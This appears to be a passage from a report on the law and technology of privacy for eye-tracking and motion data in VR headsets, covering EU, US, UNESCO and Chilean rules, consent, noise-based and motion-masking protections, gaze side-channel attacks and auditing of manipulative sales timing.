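On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A similar rule in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. The proposal would also widen the test of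 vulnerability to include any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Extreme exhaustion might qualify, but ordinary tiredness after a long session probably wouldn't.

The rules on personalisation are narrower. Article 12 would ban adverts that use profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses the GDPR's sensitive categories, which do not include personality. Article 13 would ban harmful personalised prices if the trader knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

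That standard works poorly for weak inferences. A shop whose software correctly identifies credulous customers 60% of the time can't be reasonably certain that any one of them is credulous, but it could still profit by charging the whole flagged group more. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable.

According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* tracker, before the proposal came out it was expected to tackle unfair personalisation, especially where companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised adverts that exploit these vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see many valuable ideas in the proposal but leave open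 whether it can protect consumers well against AI agents and personalised prices, the issues most relevant to a virtual salesman.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which would apply a year after entering into force. On 23 November, Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, still described the Digital Fairness Act and the Commission's changes to other digital rules as proposals.

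### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends mostly on the state. The best-known state biometric law is the one Illinois passed in 2008. It requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry, and it lets people sue companies that don't. It also protects information derived from these, but only if a company uses it to identify someone.

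A headset maker that maps a wearer's face to track expressions might be scanning face geometry. An app that receives only gaze direction is probably not collecting anything on the list. Texas has a similar list. Washington's biometric law is broader but covers only data used to identify a specific individual.

Several states have added protection for neural data. Their definitions differ in ways that matter for headsets.

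| State and year of law | Nervous system activity covered | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Central and peripheral | Only data used, or intended for use, in identification |
| California, 2024 | Central and peripheral | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana, 2025 | Central and peripheral | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation and movement |
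| Connecticut, 2025 | Central only | Probably excludes muscle signals |

In most of these states, EEG recorded by a headset add-on would count as neural data, but gaze, pupil size and facial movement generally would not, even when a company uses them to infer the same mental state. Colorado's law has the gap that Heller described, because a company could apparently infer a user's stress from EEG without triggering the neural data rule, as long as it did not intend to identify anyone.

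California's general privacy law is the main exception to the focus on identity. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to build a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, behaviour or attitudes. An extraversion score fits this description well. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose such inferences, even ones they generated themselves, to consumers who ask for their data.

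Californians can also tell companies not to sell or share their personal information. They can limit the use of sensitive information, including neural data, when a company uses it to infer characteristics about them. But the law generally lets companies draw inferences about adults without asking first, so people have to know that a profile might exist before they can use these rights.

At the federal level, three senators introduced the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act in September 2025. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and recommend rules. It would also have the Commission consider related data such as eye tracking and heart rate. The Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove unfairness, it must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid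 the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it.

### UNESCO and Chile

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' culture and science agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It covers neural data and other data that could be used to infer mental states, which can include eye-tracking data. The recommendation calls for explicit consent and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. It is not binding, but governments can draw on it when they write laws.

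Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought an Insight, a consumer EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He couldn't export his own recordings without a paid licence, while Emotiv kept them in its cloud.

In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data. Emotiv had argued that it could use anonymised data for research, but the court held that this required specific consent. The protection therefore didn't depend on whether the data could identify him, unlike protection under Article 9 of the GDPR and Illinois law. The ruling concerned brain recordings and how the company stored and reused them, so it is uncertain whether Chilean courts would treat gaze data the same way.

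### The law applied to the four cases

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to the four cases, assuming the operators are companies and the users are adults at home.

| Case | EU AI Act | Other EU law | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror game that reads fear | Allowed, but players must know that it infers emotions | Needs a legal basis for the data, probably consent | Few limits; Californians can ask to see the inferences |
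| Therapy program that reads distress | Allowed as proper treatment | Strict rules on health data | Health privacy law, if a healthcare provider runs it |
| Sales agent that waits for fatigue | Banned only if it impairs decisions and makes significant harm likely | Illegal without consent to this use; possibly an unfair practice | Possibly an unfair practice, if the injury is substantial |
| Adaptive advert the user knows about | Allowed, with notice if it infers emotions or intentions | Needs consent, which the user can withdraw | Generally allowed if the notice is accurate |

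The sales agent is the clearest case of manipulation under both philosophical accounts, but few specific rules apply to it. Fatigue is not an emotion under the AI Act, an ordinary tired customer doesn't belong to a listed vulnerable group, and most individual purchases cause too little harm to fall under the general ban. In Europe, the strongest argument against the agent is that a company that obtained gaze data to draw a sharper picture may not simply reuse it to time sales offers, whether or not the timing works.

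The same argument would not rule out an agent whose users had agreed to it, so in practice much depends on the quality of their consent.

### Whether consent can work

Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. This is difficult when people can't foresee what a signal might reveal. Someone who lets an app track their eyes so that they can select buttons by looking has little reason to expect that the data could be used to infer neuroticism. A company could also keep the recording and analyse it years later with a better model, making inferences that weren't possible when the person consented. Hosfelt and Shadowen raise a related problem, which is that visitors may not know they are in an experiment when a website continually tests new features on them and tracks how their eyes respond.

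*Invisible Risks in Virtual Reality* (Kieffer, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared people's emotional responses to a traditional lecture and to a set of storyboards telling short fictional stories. Both covered biometric profiling and overengagement, meaning design that keeps users in VR longer than is good for them. The two formats produced different patterns of emotion, and participants recognised manipulation and loss of agency in written or spoken comments. Kieffer and colleagues conclude that short stories can make otherwise imperceptible risks more concrete.

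This shows that people can grasp the general danger when somebody illustrates it. The research focused on emotional responses, so it doesn't show that people could then judge a particular permission request, or that they would refuse one. A frightening story could also mislead them if it implied that a headset reads personality far better than it does.

Consent is more realistic when it covers a particular use rather than everything a signal might reveal. People can answer "May we use your eye movements to decide when to show you offers?" without understanding pupil measurement. The company also needs to ask again before using the data for anything else, and to delete the recordings once it no longer needs them. A general agreement to "improve and personalise the service" covers inferences that nobody has described, so it can't be meaningfully informed.

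Hadan and colleagues' work on physical discomfort suggests that even a clear request for consent can come at a bad moment, and software that detects fatigue could wait for such a moment to ask. Hosfelt and Shadowen don't rely on consent alone, and argue that companies should use eye data only for necessary purposes and never sell it or use it for advertising. This rule would also protect people who agree without reading.

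## Technical protections and how well they hold

A rule against using eye data for advertising works only if companies obey it. Technical protections are meant to make misuse harder regardless of what a company has promised, either by withholding a signal from recipients or by changing it before they receive it. Ibragimov and colleagues group these protections by when they act: before the sensors record anything, before apps and other users receive live data, or before somebody releases a stored recording. Each protects only against recipients who get the data after it has been applied.

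### Before the sensors record anything

Wearers can cover the eye cameras, put on shoes that change how they walk, or deliberately move differently. Only these physical measures also work against the headset's maker, because the original signal is never digitized. But they can be tiring and uncomfortable, and they make tracking worse. Covering the cameras turns off eye tracking altogether.

A gentler option is to put the eye camera slightly out of focus, which blurs the texture of the iris. According to Bozkir and colleagues, the resulting gaze errors are no larger than those of ordinary calibration. Defocusing protects only the iris, and the camera still records where the person looks. A later test of this method used a chin rest, so its performance inside a headset is uncertain.

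### Permissions and withheld gaze

A permission prompt lets the wearer refuse to share gaze data with an app, but it usually doesn't limit what the app does with the data once the wearer agrees. It can also make the wearer choose between privacy and picture quality. On the Samsung Galaxy XR, apps can ask for coarse or fine eye tracking, but they need fine tracking for foveated rendering. Privacy policies are weak protection too. *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024) cites an analysis of 140 popular VR apps in which 70% of data transmissions were inconsistent with the app's own privacy policy.

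A headset can instead answer an app's questions about gaze without handing over the gaze itself. David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues (2021), in *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data*, designed such a system and called it a Gatekeeper. It works like this:

1. The headset calculates gaze positions and keeps them.
2. An app names a rectangle in the scene, such as a control panel in a training exercise.
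3. The headset replies with the fixations that fell inside the rectangle and how long each lasted.
4. If the app needs to react to eye movements as they happen, the headset tells it when a fixation or saccade occurs.

The Gatekeeper hides people's identities much better than their interests. The app never receives the continuous stream of gaze data, from which it could calculate the speeds and other fine details that identify people. But an advertiser could draw a rectangle around a product and learn exactly how long the wearer looked at it.

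Apple's rule that an app learns only what the wearer finally selects closes this gap. It also prevents harmless uses, such as a game character who looks up when the player looks at them. Foveated rendering can work under either system if the headset sends gaze data straight to the graphics software, but David-John and colleagues expected that some apps and websites would need the raw data to do their own foveated rendering.

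### Adding noise

When an app needs the eye-tracking stream, the headset can add random errors to it. David-John and colleagues tested this on recordings of 18 people looking at 360-degree images. The noise cut the rate of correct identification from 85% to 30%, compared with about 6% for guessing. It affected predictions of where the eyes would look next, which foveated rendering relies on, by less than 1.5 degrees, or about five centimetres at a distance of two metres. The noise makes identification much less reliable, but users are still far from anonymous.

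Differential privacy is a way to choose the amount of noise so that it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *M* be a procedure that adds noise to a result, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

Changing one person's record can make any output at most *e*^ε times as likely, so smaller values of ε give more privacy. With ε = 1, an output that appears 10% of the time with one version of the record can appear at most 27% of the time with another. The last column below shows how sure a recipient could become after seeing the output if they started out undecided between two possible records for the same person.

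| ε | *e*^ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

Adding noise to protect privacy distorts a result less when the result combines data from more people. Suppose a researcher wants to publish the average time 100 people spent looking at a poster, and each person's time is between 0 and 10 seconds. One person can change the average by at most 0.1 seconds. A standard method adds noise whose average size is this maximum change divided by ε, the privacy parameter. With ε = 1, the published figure is typically off by 0.1 seconds, a small error. If an app applies the same method to one person's time, that person can change the answer by the full 10 seconds, so the noise also averages 10 seconds and the answer is useless.

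Noise is also easier to remove from live gaze data because neighbouring readings are nearly the same. If the eye rests on one spot for a third of a second and the headset takes 90 readings a second, an app receives 30 noisy copies of one position. Averaging them cuts the error by a factor of about 5.5. Bozkir and colleagues warn that attackers can use the similarity between readings to reconstruct a signal very close to the original. Later methods reduce the problem by converting the changes between readings into frequencies and then adding noise.

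*Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) reports an early test with 20 people reading in VR. Noise added to the eye-tracking data hid their identity and gender, but a model could still tell what type of document they were reading. This works when the noise is larger than the differences between people and smaller than the differences between documents. Bozkir and colleagues do not consider this method's balance of privacy and usefulness practical, though they do for some later methods. They also describe a live test in which 11 people played a gaze-controlled game on an ordinary screen. At ε = 0.5, the players' scores fell modestly and they still tended to enjoy the game.

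### Altering movement

Head and hand movements need different treatment because they reveal body size, which can identify people. *Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (2022) introduced MetaGuard, a plug-in that adds differentially private noise to measurements such as height and arm span. Users can switch it on with one click, like a browser's private mode. In tests on recordings from earlier studies, it reduced an attacker's ability to identify people by as much as 96%.

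A stronger attack then overcame MetaGuard. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, trained a neural network on 400 recordings from each of 500 Beat Saber players. From 30 seconds of new movement, the network identified the player correctly 98% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84% when its only input was one number per frame describing the left hand's rotation. MetaGuard doesn't alter rotation, so hiding height could not stop this attack. Few people have hours of public recordings today, but regular VR users could produce that much within weeks.

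Nair and colleagues responded with a system that changes all the head and hand data at once. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained a model to judge whether two clips from different players showed the same level of the game. It was right 99.4% of the time.
2. They trained another to judge whether two clips from different levels came from the same player. It was right 92.8% of the time.
3. They trained an "anonymiser", which combines a person's movements with 32 random numbers. Its output had to look like the same level to the first model, while clips made with different random numbers had to look like different people to the second.
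4. They trained a final network to remove the jitter this introduced.

The random numbers change only between sessions, so other players see the user as the same person throughout a session but as a different person in the next. Nair and colleagues found their system at least 20 times better than earlier protections at preventing a model from linking sessions. In a study with 182 participants, the altered movement was also nearly three times harder to tell from real movement.

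The system has to work quickly, because even slight delays can make a VR user feel sick, and it can use only past movements, while an attacker can spend weeks studying the whole recording. The training also relied on Beat Saber levels, which clearly label what the player is doing. Conversations in a social app have no such labels, so it would be harder to teach a model which gestures to preserve.

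### Protecting stored recordings

Stored recordings are easier to protect than live data because they don't have to be processed in real time. A research group can use slower methods, such as k-anonymity, which changes the data until nobody can match a record to its owner with a probability above 1/*k* (10% for *k* = 10). It could instead release synthetic recordings.

Sometimes the owner does not need to release any data. *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (2026) proposes an encrypted calculation that lets two laboratories measure how similar their participants' sequences of fixations are without either seeing the other's data. It is intended for laboratories in countries with strict privacy laws. However, the laboratories can make only the comparison that the designers built into the calculation.

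Movement data is harder to protect on game leaderboards, because their operators need the original data to check for cheating. An operator could check the original and then publish an altered copy, but players would have to trust the operator with the original.

### Signals left open

A recipient who can't use one signal may switch to another. Aziz and Komogortsev showed this with recordings of 38 people who explored virtual scenes in two sessions. They protected gaze data by replacing each reading with a weighted average of the previous 1.2 seconds, and used part of MetaGuard to protect head and hand positions.

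| Data available to the attacker | Correct identification |
|---|---|
| Unprotected gaze | 62.5% |
| Protected gaze | 10% |
| Protected gaze and unprotected head position | 70% |
| Gaze, head and hands, all unprotected | 75% |
| Gaze, head and hands, all protected | 41% |

Smoothing protected identity very well when the model used gaze alone. Aziz and Komogortsev put random guessing at 2.6%, based on 38 people, but they tested each model on only the quarter of participants left out of its training. If the model chose only among those nine or ten people, guessing would score about 10%, which would mean smoothing hid their identity completely. Smoothing stopped protecting identity when the model was also given unprotected head position. With all the signals protected, the identification rate was still 41%, largely because the noise added to hand positions did not make hands any harder to recognise.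 Scores varied widely between test groups, so differences of a few points mean little.

Gaze can also leak through side channels, which indirectly reveal information that was meant to stay private. The Apple Vision Pro lets people type by looking at the keys of a virtual keyboard, and in video calls it represents them with a lifelike avatar whose eyes move with theirs. *GAZEploit* (2024) showed that someone watching the avatar could infer what its owner was typing. In tests with 30 people, the method reached over 80% precision with five guesses per keystroke. Apple fixed this in visionOS 1.3, which suspends the avatar while the virtual keyboard is in use. At other times, the avatar is still designed to show roughly where its owner is looking.

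*EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious app can estimate gaze without an avatar and without requesting eye-tracking data. Foveated rendering makes the graphics chip work harder on whatever the wearer is looking at, and the app can estimate gaze from performance figures that apps can normally read, such as the frame rate. On the Quest Pro, the estimates were off by an average of 4.4 degrees horizontally and 2.9 vertically. At two metres, this is an error of 10 to 15 centimetres, which is small enough to show which of two avatars or adverts holds someone's attention. The attack produces only one estimate a second, which is too slow to capture individual saccades. Maynard and colleagues did not test the Vision Pro, but they point out that it has both features the attack needs.

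They also built a detector that spots the attack's effect on performance, with an F1 score of 0.99. If half the test data came from attacks and the detector missed none, that score would still imply false alarms in about 2% of normal one-second windows, or roughly 70 an hour. An attacker could also vary the pattern the detector looks for. Weakening foveated rendering to a tenth of its default strength raised the horizontal error from 2.8 to 9.3 degrees for one participant, but it gives up much of the computing power that foveated rendering saves.

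### Why hiding identity leaves mood and personality

Nair and colleagues argue that anonymity also protects personal attributes, because nobody can link the attributes to a particular person. This is partly right, since a company that can't link a user's sessions can't combine the weak estimates it draws from them. But an app whose users log in can link their sessions without recognising their movements.

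A system can adapt to a user live without knowing who they are, because it can work from the current session alone. Deep motion masking deliberately preserves what a person is doing, so it still shows someone backing away from a salesman.

Randomly shifting gaze data can hide small signals that help identify a wearer, but not larger ones that show what holds their attention. For example, a headset's calibration might always be half a degree off for one wearer, which helps to identify them. Shifting all the gaze data by a random amount of up to three degrees in each session would hide this error, but an app could still tell which of two cars 20 degrees apart in a virtual showroom the person kept looking at. Personality models rely on similar patterns of attention. Removing these patterns would also remove what makes gaze useful to an app, just as removing smiles from facial movement values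 would stop an avatar from being expressive.

### What researchers have tested

Research on defences has focused on protecting users' identity. Of the 50 papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 42 protect against identifying users. Eight protect against inferring behaviour, intent or preference, six against inferring health, six against inferring demographics, and only one against inferring cognitive or emotional states. Some papers cover several risks. Twenty-eight papers protect eye movement data and two protect facial movement data. Three apply protection before the sensors collect data, 27 apply it to live data and 20 to stored data.

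The tests are also often lenient. The median paper used data from 61 people, so the results may not hold for thousands. Twenty-six papers considered only an attacker unaware of the protection, 11 considered only one who knows about it and can adapt, and five considered both. Attackers who adapt do consistently better, so results from the first 26 papers probably overstate the protection people would get.

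Only ten of the 30 papers on physical or live protections included a user study, so little is known about how these protections feel to use. In one study with 18 participants, strengthening random noise, which makes movements shake, harmed usability more than strengthening smoothing, which makes them lag.

The largest study, by Ibragimov and Ragan, asked 286 people, mostly young computer science students, to watch altered recordings of someone else playing Beat Saber. Each person saw five versions, in which the movements were on average 1 to 11 centimetres from the originals. This distance explained only 0.8% of the variation in how acceptable each person found the different versions. Their ratings of accuracy, timing, privacy risk and trust explained 37.5%. Part of this gap may arise because people answered all the questions together, so someone who liked a recording may have rated everything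 about it favourably. The result still suggests that designers can't judge acceptability from distance alone. Participants never used the protection themselves, so the study can't show whether it would make anyone clumsy or sick.

### The company that owns the sensors

None of the software protections described here stops a company that controls the headset from reading the original signal, because the headset's cameras and operating system handle that signal before any protection is applied. David-John and colleagues state that their design assumes the platform can be trusted. Only measures wearers take themselves, such as covering the cameras, work without that assumption.

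Processing the data on the device would reduce the risk. If the headset deletes gaze data after using it, the company has no archive to reanalyse with a better model, sell, or lose in a breach. But the headset could still detect that its wearer is tired and choose that moment to show an offer, without sending any gaze data anywhere. Federated learning lets many headsets jointly train a model while each keeps its own recordings, but the company still ends up with a model that it could run on everyone.

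Outside auditors could check whether a company does what it says by inspecting the software and the data leaving the headset. The study of 140 apps shows that outsiders can find broken promises from network traffic alone. Cryptographic checks at start-up could confirm that a headset runs the version the auditors examined, although each update would need a new review. To detect manipulation, auditors would also need records of when the system showed offers and what the sensors registered just before. If offers appeared more often after signs of fatigue than at other times, the company would have to explain why.
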